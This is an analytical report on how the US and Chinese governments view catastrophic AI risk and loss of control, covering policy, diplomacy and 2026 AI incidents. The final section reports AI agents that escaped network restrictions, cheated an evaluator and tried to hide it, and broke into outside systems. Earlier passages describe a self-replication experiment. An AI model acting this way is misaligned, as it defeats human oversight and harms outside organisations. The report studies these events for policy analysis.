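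The June order also links the government's access to a model with that model's release. But OpenAI was still evaluating the agents that broke into Hugging Face that summer, so a review before release might not have stopped them.

The NSA's work might still be useful against loss of control, even if nobody there believes in that risk. Hacking is one of the skills an AI system would need to escape, and a government that learns to test models for hacking can later test them for deception. But a model can pass as safe on a hacking test while hiding its reasoning from its developers.

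The administration does worry about who controls the models. The Pentagon designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk (Roytburg, 2026, *Trump calls AI oversight a 'globalist scheme'*). The dispute began when Anthropic sought assurances that the military would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or mass surveillance of Americans. Officials feared that a company could restrain the government's AI, while Anthropic wanted restraints because it feared what the AI would do without them.

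### Super intelligence at the United Nations

Trump responded with a series of posts after Amodei called for a slowdown on 12 September. On 14 September he wrote "I am the Hoax Buster" and compared the fear that AI would destroy the world to the "Global Warming Scam". RTL Today's *Truth Social posts* (2026) quotes him as saying that the only guardrail AI needed was a "STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT". ABC News' *OpenAI CEO calls for AI pacing* (2026) reports that he insisted the same day that he was not playing down the risk.

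On 22 September Trump took the argument to the UN General Assembly. He said the United States "totally rejects any attempt to construct a globalist scheme" to control AI, and that the people now claiming AI would kill everyone had also predicted that global warming would do so within 12 years. *Is it 'killer robots' or 'super intelligence'?* (Borenstein, 2026) checked this against the 2018 UN report Trump seemed to have in mind. The report said the world was 12 years from a long-term breach of 1.5 degrees of warming, not that everyone would die. Even if the climate warning had been wrong, that would reveal little about AI, since the two predictions rest on different evidence and largely come from different people.

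Trump also announced that AI would from now on be called "super intelligence", because "artificial" made it sound fake. *Trump rejects AI regulation, citing parallels with climate change in UN address* (Kovac, 2026) quotes him as saying that it was "actually amazing, but we have to be careful". The new name makes agreement harder to recognise, because an American official who promises to lead the world in superintelligence may now mean either chatbots or the far-beyond-human AI that many researchers want to prohibit.

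Michael Kratsios, the White House science adviser, addressed the Security Council the next day, at the session where Amodei and Sam Altman appealed for international safeguards. He was more careful than Trump, saying the worries about control were "not a reason to pause its further development" or to build new global institutions, but not calling them a hoax (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*). According to Anadolu Ajansı's *ABD'li yetkili, "süper yapay zekaya" yönelik küresel kontrol mekanizmasına karşı olduklarını belirtti*, he also wanted each country to build its own capacity to understand and use the technology, and said the United States was already taking steps to develop it safely.

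Kratsios had told the same Council in September 2025 that the UN would not dictate American AI policy, according to the Lexington Institute's *Kratsios On AI*. In New Delhi in February 2026, he said that "we totally reject global governance of AI", as quoted by Common Dreams. His conclusion was the same before and after the Hugging Face breach, which suggests that it depends more on his view of international institutions than on his estimate of the danger.

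Vance's position falls between those of the two men. In mid-September, he told reporters that the administration was concerned about AI's risks and wanted careful rules. But he found it strange that so many leading companies were begging for regulation, and he compared their request to a "Trojan horse" (凤凰网's *万斯称AI公司主动寻求监管像“特洛伊木马”，特朗普拒绝放缓AI发展* (2026)). He advised Americans that they "should not be scared" (Sunil's *JD Vance rejects calls to slow AI development* (2026)). Two weeks later, he dismissed the idea of AI becoming Skynet, the machine that attacks humanity in the *Terminator* films, but warned that frontier models already posed significant cybersecurity risks (IANS's *AI won't become Skynet, says Vance* (2026)).

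The president, his science adviser and his vice president agree on the policy but not on the risk. The president denies the extreme danger, the science adviser denies that it justifies global rules, and the vice president accepts cyber misuse as a risk but rejects loss of control as one.

### The case for not slowing down

A good argument for the administration's position is that if advanced AI will decide which country is strongest militarily and economically, an American slowdown that China did not match would hand that power to an authoritarian state. Truthdig's critical account, *Why Trump Opted for Existential AI Risks* (2026), describes this as the centre of the administration's reasoning, which makes any slowdown a strategic danger. One does not have to trust Trump to find the argument plausible, since Amodei has the same fear.

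The administration can add that an international body would restrain only the countries that obey it, at least until somebody can verify what goes on inside a data centre. It can also point out that it already has strong powers and used them in June, when it took two models off the market within days of a specific warning, without a treaty or a new law. General rules written in advance might have addressed the wrong danger, and they would also have delayed medicines and growth. Officials also have good reason to be suspicious when the largest companies in an industry ask for regulation.

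Whether the argument from rivalry succeeds depends heavily on how likely humanity is to lose control of AI, a probability that no official has stated. Suppose a slowdown would raise the chance of a Chinese lead from 10% to 30% but halve the chance of losing control. Suppose also that a Chinese lead counts as one unit of harm and losing control as ten. Slowing down then adds 0.2 units of expected harm and removes five times the initial chance of losing control. The two are equal when that chance is 4%, so an official who puts it at 1% should race and one who puts it at 10% should slow down. These numbers are invented, but they show that the president's policy could be sensible for someone who thinks loss of control is very unlikely and reckless for someone who accepts even the lower estimates that several company heads have given.

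Trump told reporters that whoever wins in AI wins. Being first is an advantage only if the winner can control the AI, so his argument assumes that AI can be controlled, which is the question in dispute. It also assumes that China is racing. Stan (2026), in *"I am the Hoax Buster," Trump says of AI safety fears*, notes that Trump claimed, without giving a source, that President Xi had just announced that China would do nothing to stand in AI's way.

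Suspicion of the AI companies' motives is weak for a different reason: Vance and Trump disagree about how regulation would affect the companies. Vance thinks they want it because it would help them, while Trump asked why they would want rules that would "drive them into oblivion and bankruptcy". Both claims can't be true of the same rules, and if Trump is right, the companies' request for them is evidence that their concern about the risk is sincere.

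The claim that the government can act when necessary is the most persuasive, because it has already done so. But it used a tool made for other purposes, and its letter stopped American users as well as foreign ones. Saif Khan, who advised the Biden administration on technology, blamed the earlier "dismissiveness of the risks" for a lack of preparation and expert staff, according to the trade publication PYMNTS. He called the resulting system "almost vibes-based". Acting late also works only if the danger becomes apparent while there is time to respond. A company can report a broken guardrail before anyone exploits it, but if a system conceals what it is doing, the danger may not be discovered in time.

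### Congress and the states

Views in Congress range more widely than the administration's. In September 2026 Sanders, a Vermont independent, and Representative Greg Casar, a Texas Democrat, introduced a bill that would ban superintelligent AI and any system with certain "precursor" traits, pause the development of advanced AI, and set up a federal department for AI. The libertarian magazine Reason objected that the bill's definitions would criminalize building today's models. The bill has not become law, and by November Casar was prioritizing a narrower ban on AI that builds better AI.

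Other proposals come from both parties. In September 2025 the Republican senator Josh Hawley and the Democrat Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill that would make developers submit advanced models to the Department of Energy for testing, including for the likelihood of loss of control. In the House, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, have backed a joint draft of AI legislation. Obernolte has long wanted a single federal framework instead of fifty state ones. Co-sponsors don't have to agree about the risk of extinction to support the same bill. One may want federal testing because they think models are dangerous, and another because companies would find one national standard easier to follow than several state ones.

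Congress has not passed any of these, so the only American laws aimed at catastrophic AI risk are state laws. California's SB 53, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in September 2025, defines such a risk as one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The definition covers models that help with weapons, carry out cyberattacks or serious crimes autonomously, or evade the control of their developer or user. Large developers must publish their plans for managing these risks and report serious incidents to the state. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed a similar law that December, the RAISE Act, which gives developers 72 hours to report incidents.

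By passing these laws, two large states have accepted that loss of control is possible and worth monitoring, which is more than the federal government has said since 2025. The laws do not indicate how likely the states think it is. The penalties are also small for the companies covered, at most $1 million per violation in California.

Trump has tried to stop states from regulating AI. On 8 December 2025, he wrote that "There must be only One Rulebook", in a post reproduced in the National Law Review's *Trump's December Surprise Takes Aim at State AI Laws* (2025). Three days later, he signed an order to discourage state AI laws and asked for federal legislation to override them. An earlier draft of the order had met opposition from both Republicans and Democrats in Congress, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster (2025). About a week after the order, Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act.

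### Is the danger becoming a partisan question?

Voting records suggest that the parties were not far apart on AI regulation in 2025. That July, the Republican-controlled Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from Trump's main budget bill. In the New York Assembly, Democrats backed the RAISE Act unanimously and Republicans split almost evenly, but every Republican who voted in the State Senate supported it. The federal vote is weaker evidence about senators' views of catastrophic risk than its margin implies, because many of them wanted to protect children or musicians from AI, or simply to defend their states' right to legislate.

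Polling from the same year is consistent with this. The Pew Research Center found that 50% of Republicans and 51% of Democrats were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, compared with 45% and 31% in 2021. More Republicans (54%) than Democrats (36%) trusted the United States to regulate AI effectively, which probably reflects who was president. These questions were about AI in general, so people who said they were concerned may have been thinking of problems such as chatbots in schools rather than extinction.

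Republicans and Democrats had moved further apart by 2026. At a House hearing in January, Democrats attacked Kratsios over the administration's campaign against AI rules in the states and abroad (Lima-Strong, 2026, in *Transcript*). In September the Republican Speaker, Mike Johnson, backed Trump's posts, while Democrats used the president's resistance to regulation against his party in the midterm campaign. Trump's comparison with climate change encourages voters to treat AI risk as another issue on which they already have a side. The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, had warned of "killer robots". Henry Hoffmann, who chairs the computer science department at the University of Chicago, complained to Borenstein that Guterres and Trump both "push people to pick a team".

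It is too early to say that voters have gone along with the hoax posts. The polls above predate them, and several well-known figures on the right, including Hawley and Steve Bannon, had already taken the other side. Partisan division is more likely to begin over whether the government should slow AI down than over whether AI could cause a catastrophe, because the parties already have opposite instincts about regulation. But people often adjust their view of a danger to fit the position they have taken on the remedy.

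### After the next election

Biden's order lasted less than 15 months. About 16 months after revoking it, Trump signed one that PPC Land considers structurally close to it, although Biden's reporting requirement was mandatory. The fear of AI-enabled cyberattacks and the testing of models at the Commerce Department therefore outlasted a change of president, but recognition of loss of control did not. The fear of cyberattacks probably lasted because the NSA and the Pentagon have employed people to guard against hackers for decades, under both parties, and those people stay when a president leaves. In 2025 no comparable part of the government focused mainly on loss of control.

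An American signature on a declaration about catastrophic risk is evidence of what one administration believes, and the next can quickly withdraw it. This makes common knowledge among states hard to maintain, because each must judge both whether the US government sees the danger now and whether it still will in four years. The deadlock in Congress matters partly because a law would last longer than an executive order.

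The next president could as easily be more worried than Trump as less. Vance might win Trump's voters without sharing his certainty, and Galbraith (2026), in *Vance's "Frankenstein" AI defense is a blueprint for 2028*, expects other Republicans to copy Vance's half-sceptical manner. A Democrat might restore loss of control to federal policy on the first day, but if the subject had become a Democratic cause, the next Republican would have an extra reason to remove it again. Trump's term runs until January 2029, so if Amodei's forecast of serious danger within 6 to 12 months of September 2026 is even roughly right, the views of the people now in office are the ones that matter.

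## Do China's leaders and AI companies see the same danger as the Americans?

Officially, China's government worries more about losing control of AI than the Trump administration does. Trump claimed in September 2026 that President Xi Jinping would do nothing to hinder AI, but two months earlier Xi had told a conference in Shanghai that AI must always stay under human control. He repeated this to Trump in Shenzhen in November. But the Chinese policy terms for "safety" and "control" have meanings that the English words lack, so the two governments may not fear the same thing.

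### "Safety" and "control" in Chinese

The Chinese word *anquan* means both safety and security, and officials use it for everything from food inspections to political stability. A chatbot has an *anquan* problem if it explains how to make nerve gas or if it criticises the Communist Party.

China's binding rules mostly address the second kind of problem. Since August 2023, a company has had to pass a security assessment and register before it offers the public a chatbot that could influence opinion. In early 2024 TC260, the committee that writes China's cybersecurity standards, explained how to test them. A model must refuse at least 95% of a set of forbidden questions, and the list of forbidden content begins with violations of "core socialist values", such as inciting people to overthrow the state. The committee also told developers to watch for models that might deceive people or copy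 themselves, but it set no pass mark for either.

The word "controllable" is also ambiguous. In April 2025 Xi led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the party's two dozen or so top leaders. He said AI brought unprecedented risks as well as opportunities, and he wanted systems for monitoring the technology, warning of risks and responding to emergencies, so that AI would be "safe, reliable and controllable". He also called for "independent and controllable" chips and software, meaning that China should not depend on foreign suppliers. Self-reliance was the session's main theme. So when a Chinese official says that AI must be controllable, the official may be worried that AI will escape human control or that the United States will cut off China's access to technology.

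### Loss of control in the official texts

"Always under human control" is a clearer phrase, and Chinese officials have used it since Xi announced the Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023. The Initiative calls on developers to make AI more explainable and predictable and to keep it under human control. It also opposes misuse by terrorists, the manipulation of public opinion, and "technological monopolies" that cut countries off from the AI supply chain. The last of these is a complaint about American chip controls. The Initiative covers loss of control in one clause and doesn't explain how it might happen.

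In September 2024, TC260 warned in its AI Safety Governance Framework that future AI might acquire outside resources, copy itself, become self-aware, seek power and compete with people for control. It also warned that AI could be used for cyberattacks and could help non-experts who want nuclear, biological or chemical weapons. When the committee revised the framework a year later, it added that AI's abilities might improve suddenly and unexpectedly, and it made preventing loss of control a guiding principle. Western safety researchers would recognise almost all of these concerns, although an AI system would not need to be self-aware to escape human control. Both editions are guidance, and companies face no penalty for ignoring them.

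Xi's Shanghai speech of 17 July 2026 drew on this work. According to CCTV News' *独家视频丨习近平：确保人工智能始终处于人类控制之下* (2026), he asked for close attention to AI's "internal and derived" risks, and for laws, monitoring, early warning and emergency response. He had given the Politburo nearly the same list, but "internal" and "derived" are categories from the 2025 framework, so the committee's classification has evidently reached his speechwriters. He had also told the Politburo that AI should be "controllable", which could be read as a remark about chip suppliers. In Shanghai he ruled out that reading by saying that AI must always remain under human control.

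China's government therefore accepts that loss of control is possible and has described it in some detail, so it meets the first two levels of agreement. None of these texts says how likely loss of control is or when it might happen, but they still go further than Trump's executive order of June 2026, which leaves it out.

### Is the concern diplomatic?

Xi has good reasons to sound responsible whatever he believes. American officials have refused global rules for AI, which lets China pose as the reasonable power. *联播+丨面对AI时代之问 习近平以三喻作答* (2026), a state television commentary on the Shanghai speech, emphasizes his remark that AI should be a symphony of global cooperation and not one country's solo. Just before the conference, 29 countries founded a World AI Cooperation Organization in Shanghai, and Xi offered developing countries 5,000 training places over five years. In September the foreign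 ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said that the UN should be the main channel for governing AI. Xinhua's *China is willing to maintain exchanges with U.S. through inter-governmental dialogue* (2026) also reports that he described talks with Washington as integral to the "strategic stability" Beijing wants in the overall relationship.

China also trails the United States in advanced chips, so it would gain from rules that slowed the leader down. Its state media often illustrate the danger with American failures. CCTV News' *世界周刊丨中美AI “拐点”？* (2026) describes a US military system that mistook a merchant ship's cargo for nuclear material and an OpenAI agent that entered an Australian government system.

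Diplomacy is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because the warnings don't appear mainly in speeches to foreigners. Xi raised AI's risks with his own officials at a Politburo session. In July 2024 the party's Central Committee put an oversight system for AI safety into its plan for domestic reform, and in early 2025 the government added AI to the hazards in its national emergency plan. The timing is also weak evidence against the diplomatic explanation. China was calling for human control of AI in 2023, when Washington was promoting safety too and Beijing could not yet distinguish itself by doing so. A sceptic can answer that the Initiative appeared two weeks before the Bletchley summit, and that TC260 published its framework in English as well as Chinese.

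There is also reason to think the Chinese Communist Party is sincere about the risk of losing control of AI, because it tolerates no rival centre of power and so would not want a machine that nobody can command.

China's government routinely makes companies censor their chatbots, but it is not known to have delayed a model over fears that it might escape control, or to have made any other significant sacrifice to reduce that risk. In Shanghai, Xi compared AI to a fine horse that should run both fast and steadily, and his government is pushing AI into factories, farms and hospitals as quickly as it can. China's leaders probably think loss of control is possible but consider preventing it less important than growth, political stability and independence from American technology.

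### Chinese scientists

China's leading researchers have been much more specific about the danger than its politicians. Ya-Qin Zhang, a former president of the search company Baidu, and Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences both signed the one-sentence 2023 statement on the risk of extinction from AI. In March 2024 Zhang and Andrew Yao, a Turing Award winner, met Western colleagues in Beijing. They endorsed the same list of red lines for AI systems as Hinton and Bengio: copying or improving themselves without human approval, seeking power, helping to make weapons of mass destruction, carrying out serious cyberattacks, and deceiving their designers.

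Researchers at Fudan University in Shanghai then tested one of those red lines. In a December 2024 paper, Xudong Pan and colleagues gave two openly available models, one from Meta and one from Alibaba, the software they needed to run commands on a computer, and told them to replicate themselves. A trial counted as a success if a separate working copy of the model was running at the end. Meta's model succeeded in 50% of trials and Alibaba's in 90%. The experiment shows that both models could carry out the technical steps. It does not show that either would try to escape, because they were told to replicate, were given the tools and faced no attempts to stop them.

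In July 2025, the Shanghai AI Laboratory, a state-backed research institute, and Concordia AI, a Beijing safety consultancy, published a framework for managing catastrophic AI risks. It sets two thresholds for each risk. A model that crosses the yellow line needs extra safeguards and a restricted release, and one that crosses the red line should not be developed or deployed further. Most Western companies' frameworks lack thresholds this definite.

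The laboratory applied the scheme to recent Chinese and American models. None crossed a red line, and none crossed the yellow line for hacking or for doing AI research without supervision. Most crossed the yellow line for persuasion and manipulation, and some reasoning models crossed it for deception or self-replication. The testers could not rule out that models had crossed it for biological and chemical weapons. The results are more than a year old, which is a long time for tests of this kind, but they show that a Chinese state laboratory was looking for the same behaviour that worries safety teams in San Francisco. The framework is voluntary, and the laboratory cannot make DeepSeek or Alibaba use it.

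### Chinese companies

Three Chinese developers signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments from the Seoul summit. Zhipu, now Z.ai, signed at the start, and 01.AI and MiniMax signed later. None of the three was among the twelve signatories that had published the promised safety framework by the end of 2025.

In December 2024, seventeen Chinese companies, including Alibaba, Baidu, DeepSeek, Huawei and Tencent, signed a set of domestic commitments drafted by an industry alliance. They promised to set up safety teams, test their models for weaknesses, protect data and support research on the safety of frontier systems. The text resembles the Seoul commitments in most respects, but it does not set a level of risk at which a company would have to stop.

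Outside testing suggests that the promises had limited effect at first. In September 2025 the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation reported that DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests when testers used a common trick to bypass its safeguards, compared with 8% for American models. The testers worked for a rival government, but their method was ordinary and the gap is too wide to blame on bias.

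Moonshot, another Chinese developer, has since given up some capability to limit misuse. It removed material on cyberattacks from the training of Kimi K3.1 Pro, which it released in October 2026. The Next Web reported that this lowered the model's score on a hacking test from 90.5% to 81%, doubling its failure rate. The model's predecessor had scored 33%, so the precaution slowed the rise in hacking ability but didn't stop it. In November Moonshot published the model's weights, and anyone who has them can train the missing material back in.

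Moonshot's decision suggests that the company takes misuse seriously, or at least expects customers and governments to, but it doesn't show whether the company worries about losing control of AI. The heads of Chinese companies have said much less about loss of control than their American counterparts, and none is known for giving a probability of catastrophe. Eddie Wu, the chief executive of Alibaba, said in September 2025 that human-level AI was a certainty and that the real goal was superintelligence, which he presented as an opportunity. Chen Deli, a senior researcher at DeepSeek, was more pessimistic that November and urged companies to act as whistle-blowers, but he was mainly worried about job losses. Chinese executives may say less about loss of control because they are less afraid of it, or because they prefer not to say publicly that a technology central to the party's plans could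 end in disaster.

### The talks, from Geneva to Washington

Presidents Biden and Xi agreed to government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. The first round took place in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, the Chinese complained about American restrictions, and the two sides issued no joint statement. No second round followed while Biden was in office.

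In Lima that November, the two presidents affirmed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments reported this in matching terms. It is the most exact statement about an AI danger that the two countries have made together, and it was easy to make, since neither wants a computer to start a nuclear war. But it does not address the case of an officer who is formally in control but has five minutes to decide and only an AI system's reading of the radar to go on.

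Trump and Xi revived the talks in Beijing in May 2026 amid deep suspicion. Axios' *Trump aims to defy gravity with Beijing friendship summit* (2026) lists recent American accusations, including a White House memo's allegation of "industrial-scale" Chinese campaigns to steal frontier AI. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent nevertheless told CNBC that the two countries would set up a protocol to keep the most advanced models away from terrorists and other rogue actors.

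Both governments fear terrorists, so the aim was uncontroversial, but the means would be contentious. Chinese companies publish the weights of their best models for anyone to download, including terrorists, while the leading American companies mostly keep theirs private, so a serious protocol would require much more of Chinese developers than of American ones. Moonshot released the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro six months after Bessent's announcement. CCTV News' *中美达成八点成果共识* (2026), the Chinese list of what the two presidents agreed in September, does not mention a protocol.

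Governments can also talk about a danger without sharing a fear of it. In July, former American officials recommended the US-China AI dialogue as a way for Washington to learn about Beijing's advances and vulnerabilities, according to *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026). That would be a good reason to attend even for an official who thought the catastrophic risks were imaginary.

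Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) reports that the two sides discussed AI again in September, this time within trade negotiations. The Americans proposed an alert system for AI incidents that threaten national security. Xi then made a state visit to Washington from 23 to 25 September, and the two governments announced a regular dialogue and a channel for reporting incidents.

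### Comparing the two sides' accounts

The American and Chinese announcements from September, printed together in *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), match almost word for word, so negotiators had evidently agreed on the text. The main difference is the name of the technology. The White House said both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence" (CBS News, *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel*, 2026), but the Chinese version uses "AI" throughout.

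The accounts of the Shenzhen meeting on 19 November differ much more. Xinhua published the Chinese readout, *习近平会见美国总统特朗普* (杨 and 王, 2026), that afternoon. Bessent described the meeting on American television the next day, and AsiaOne reported his remarks in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026).

| | American account | Chinese account |
|---|---|---|
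| Name of the technology | "Super intelligence" | "Artificial intelligence" |
| Dialogue (September) | On "risks and benefits", by November | On "risks and benefits", in November |
| Incident channel (September) | Agreed, with no definition of an incident | Agreed, with no definition of an incident |
| Danger discussed in Shenzhen | Military action without human involvement | AI safety risks in general |
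| Remedy discussed in Shenzhen | A human involved in every major military operation | More communication, and AI always under human control |

Even in the Chinese readout, Xi speaks of artificial intelligence and Trump of super intelligence, so each man seems to have used his own term.

The difference over what they discussed in Shenzhen matters more. Bessent called the military agreement one of the trip's major achievements, yet the Chinese readout does not mention military AI. Xi's remarks cover all AI. Both versions involve human control, but they address different dangers. A general who approves a strike on a faulty AI system's advice satisfies Bessent's rule, because a human was involved. If an AI agent escapes from a civilian data centre, that breaks Xi's principle, but Bessent's military rule does not apply.

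Bessent's rule is also vague. He spoke first of "any military decisions" and then of "major" operations. A government could let a swarm of small drones choose targets under the second version but not the first. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) notes that neither side has explained how the agreement will work. BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reports that the presidents agreed on "minimum guardrails", a phrase missing from the Chinese readout, and that Trump said they had discussed superintelligence without defining it.

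In a speech on 10 November, before the trip, Bessent said he expected the two countries to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). He also spoke of "keeping human judgment firmly in command of this technology", which is close to Xi's formula. Neither his account of Shenzhen nor China's mentions such an exchange. On 24 November Caixin's *中美人工智能对话，下一步该谈什么* (2026), an opinion piece by Gilad Abiri, still described the next round of the dialogue as scheduled for that month.

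Abiri calls the September agreement a good first step but notes that an incident channel helps only after something has gone wrong. He wants the two governments to discuss what developers must do before they release a powerful system. Washington is unlikely to welcome that discussion. *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026) quotes the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, warning that dialogue "cannot be allowed to drift toward global governance".

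The channel could still begin to create common knowledge in a way that speeches can't. If Beijing reported that a Chinese AI agent had broken out of its test environment, Washington would learn that Beijing considered this dangerous, and Beijing would know that Washington knew. But the two governments would first have to agree on what to report. If a Chinese agent broke into a bank in Singapore without anyone's orders, Beijing might think this was no business of Washington's, and Washington, on finding out, might conclude that Beijing was hiding accidents. A frank report would also reveal to a rival how capable the agent was.

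It is unclear whether the channel is operating yet. Kevin Rudd of the Asia Society said in a CCTV programme in early October that he understood it was already running, but five weeks later Bessent still described it as something the two sides had agreed to establish.

### Do the powers agree on four extreme risks?

The Strategic Foresight Group, a think tank, is more hopeful. Its July 2026 report, *The Essential Convergence*, argues that governments with very different political systems have come to recognize the same few dangers: cyber escalation, biological and chemical weapons, mass manipulation, and loss of control. GCSP's *The U.S. And China Agree On Almost Nothing Except AI’s Deadliest Risks* (2026) presents this argument and calls these dangers "the four risks nobody disputes", though it concedes that loss of control is the most debated.

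Applied to the governments in Washington and Beijing, the claim gets mixed grades:

| | Does a danger exist? | Is it the same danger? | How likely is it? | How soon? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cyber escalation | Both say yes | Partly, but each suspects the other | No shared estimate | Washington says now, Beijing gives no date |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Both say yes | Yes | No shared estimate | Washington says perhaps soon, Beijing gives no date |
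| Mass manipulation | Beijing says yes, Washington mostly avoids the subject | No | No shared estimate | No shared date |
| Loss of control | Beijing says yes, Washington sends mixed signals | Not clearly | No shared estimate | Beijing places it in the future |

The two governments agree most about biological and chemical weapons, and neither would gain anything if a terrorist obtained a new pathogen. TC260 and Trump's AI Action Plan of 2025 both describe AI helping people make weapons they could not have made alone, which Bessent's protocol was supposed to prevent.

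The American and Chinese governments both fear that AI will be used for hacking, but each sees the other as the hacker, so their shared fear can lead to an arms race as easily as to a treaty. Bessent said after Shenzhen that the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models, which he said attackers were already using, was for American laboratories to stay ahead. That same week the Commerce Department tightened China's access to advanced chips. Wang Yi, the Chinese foreign minister, had reported after the Washington summit that the two presidents would jointly guard against the misuse of AI. But in the same account, *开辟大国相处正确之道 书写中美关系历史新篇* (2026), he said that the two countries should not be putting up defences against each other.

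Manipulation should not be on the list of shared dangers, because China's government wants to prevent some speech that the American government wants to protect. China's 2023 Initiative opposes using AI to sway public opinion or meddle in a country's internal affairs, and Beijing could apply that to foreign criticism of its own rule. The Trump administration sees the policing of misinformation as censorship, and in its 2025 Action Plan it told the government's standards agency to delete the word "misinformation" from its guidance on AI risk.

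On loss of control, GCSP's evidence of agreement comes mainly from the people most worried about it, rather than from national leaders. For the United States, the think tank cites a draft bill in Congress and the laws of California and New York, and for China it cites the Shanghai AI Laboratory's voluntary framework. These resemble one another, as do the red lines that Yao and Hinton both endorsed. So the most worried people in each country largely agree, which would help if their governments wanted to write common tests. But Trump has called the fear a hoax, Vance has dismissed it as science fiction, and Xi's government has accepted it without binding any company to act on it. The two governments could easily use the incident channel to find out whether they agree on more than this, by writing down that an AI system evading its own developer counts as an incident, as California's law already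 does.

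## Did the AI incidents of 2026 bring governments closer together?

Before the United States and China agreed in September 2026 to report AI incidents to each other, AI agents had broken into several companies and an Australian government portal. Nobody died, and the known damage was slight. But many people in the field had long expected governments to take catastrophic AI risk seriously only after an accident, and these were the first accidents that could test that expectation.

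### Does it take a disaster?

A warning shot is an AI incident, short of catastrophe, that might persuade decision-makers that the danger is real. On the most pessimistic view, only a large disaster will persuade them. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at the University of California, Berkeley, told NDTV around the time of the New Delhi summit that the head of one AI company thought "the best case would be a Chernobyl-scale disaster", because it would get governments to regulate. In Noema's *AI Has Entered The 'Loss Of Control' Transition*, Russell says the executive expected governments to step in only after such a disaster, or not at all.

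The Chernobyl explosion of 1986 killed about 30 people within months and drove hundreds of thousands from their homes, so it is a grim best case. The claim is also hearsay from an executive whom Russell does not name, and running an AI company gives nobody special insight into how ministers think. Still, the reasoning is familiar from other kinds of regulation. A politician who acts early immediately faces lost investment and angry companies, and gets little credit for preventing a disaster. After a disaster, voters can see the harm that inaction caused.

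Other people who fear AI think governments can come to share their concern without a disaster. Concern has grown for years without one, and it grew especially fast in 2026. They think most politicians would care about the risk if they paid attention to it, and that an open letter or a harmless incident can get their attention. Lost jobs might turn voters against AI well before any AI system escapes. Politicians would also be among the victims of a catastrophe, so they have a personal reason to prepare for one in advance, as governments do for war.

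Another argument is that the first serious loss of control could also be the last. A system capable of seizing power would have reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped, so a convincing smaller disaster might never come. That is a good reason not to wait for one, but leaders may still wait, because people often put off wise precautions.

The two camps, and a milder version of the warning-shot idea that lies between them, make different predictions about 2026:

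| | Before the incidents | After the incidents |
|---|---|---|
| Only a disaster will do | Little agreement | Little change, because nobody died |
| A minor incident is enough | Little agreement | A sudden change, including among governments that were not worried before |
| No incident is needed | Steadily growing agreement | The same trend continues |

### What happened, and what people blamed

Leaders discussed the breach of Hugging Face more than any other incident. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control* describes how agents that OpenAI was training and evaluating on cybersecurity tasks between May and July 2026 got past network restrictions, communicated between runs that OpenAI meant to keep separate, cheated an evaluator and tried to hide it. They compromised parts of OpenAI's own systems as well as Hugging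 Face's, and no human directed the individual steps. According to Scientific American, Hugging Face said that the intruder had reached several credentials and a limited set of internal data, but that it had found no evidence of tampering with its public models.

In June, an OpenAI agent also breached a data portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The Australian government did not learn of the breach until September, as Information Age reported in *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026). Prime Minister Anthony Albanese called the direct effects minor but the incident "completely unacceptable".

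Between 30 July and 9 September, Anthropic disclosed four incidents of its own, which it examines in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). In each, Claude models broke into real outside systems during a cybersecurity test. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. One model uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository.

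All these incidents stemmed partly from how companies run their tests, and several commentators thought that fully explained them. Saxe, a security expert, told Scientific American that people would come to see the Hugging Face breach as a turning point in AI safety, but also that better planning could have limited it, though he did not know the details of OpenAI's arrangements. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going “Rogue”* (2026) objects that the word "rogue" attributes human qualities to software and obscures more important issues. Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, go further, accusing the UN panel of turning corporate misconduct into "a technical mystery requiring computational fixes" and neglecting liability, a remedy that already exists.

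Anthropic blamed both its models and its set-up. It judged the models' behaviour misaligned because they had pursued their tasks recklessly and discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, but it found no attempt at concealment.

These explanations are more compatible than they seem, because the incident at Anthropic had two necessary causes. The misconfigured network made it possible, but a model that took the signs of a real target seriously would still have stopped. Someone who already favoured better security and someone who already favoured better-behaved agents could therefore both correctly cite the incident as support for their view.

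Some of the causes are easier to remove than others. Engineers know how to isolate a network, but the UN panel leaves open whether today's safeguards will work on agents that understand them and plan around them. The problem also wasn't confined to one company. CNN reported in August that a Meta model had hacked another company during a test, and The Indian Express reported in September that Google's Gemini had hacked three. Four leading developers can all be careless, and competition gives them reason to be, but the more companies this happens to, the less reassuring it is to blame one company's carelessness.

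Astral Codex Ten's *The Hugging Face Incident* uses Samuel Hammond's distinction between an AI that misbehaves and a true "rogue AI", which has escaped its servers and is acting to evade human control. By that standard, the breach was misbehaviour rather than a loss of control in the strictest sense. Governments therefore had to decide whether it made a true rogue AI more believable.

### Two months, then two weeks

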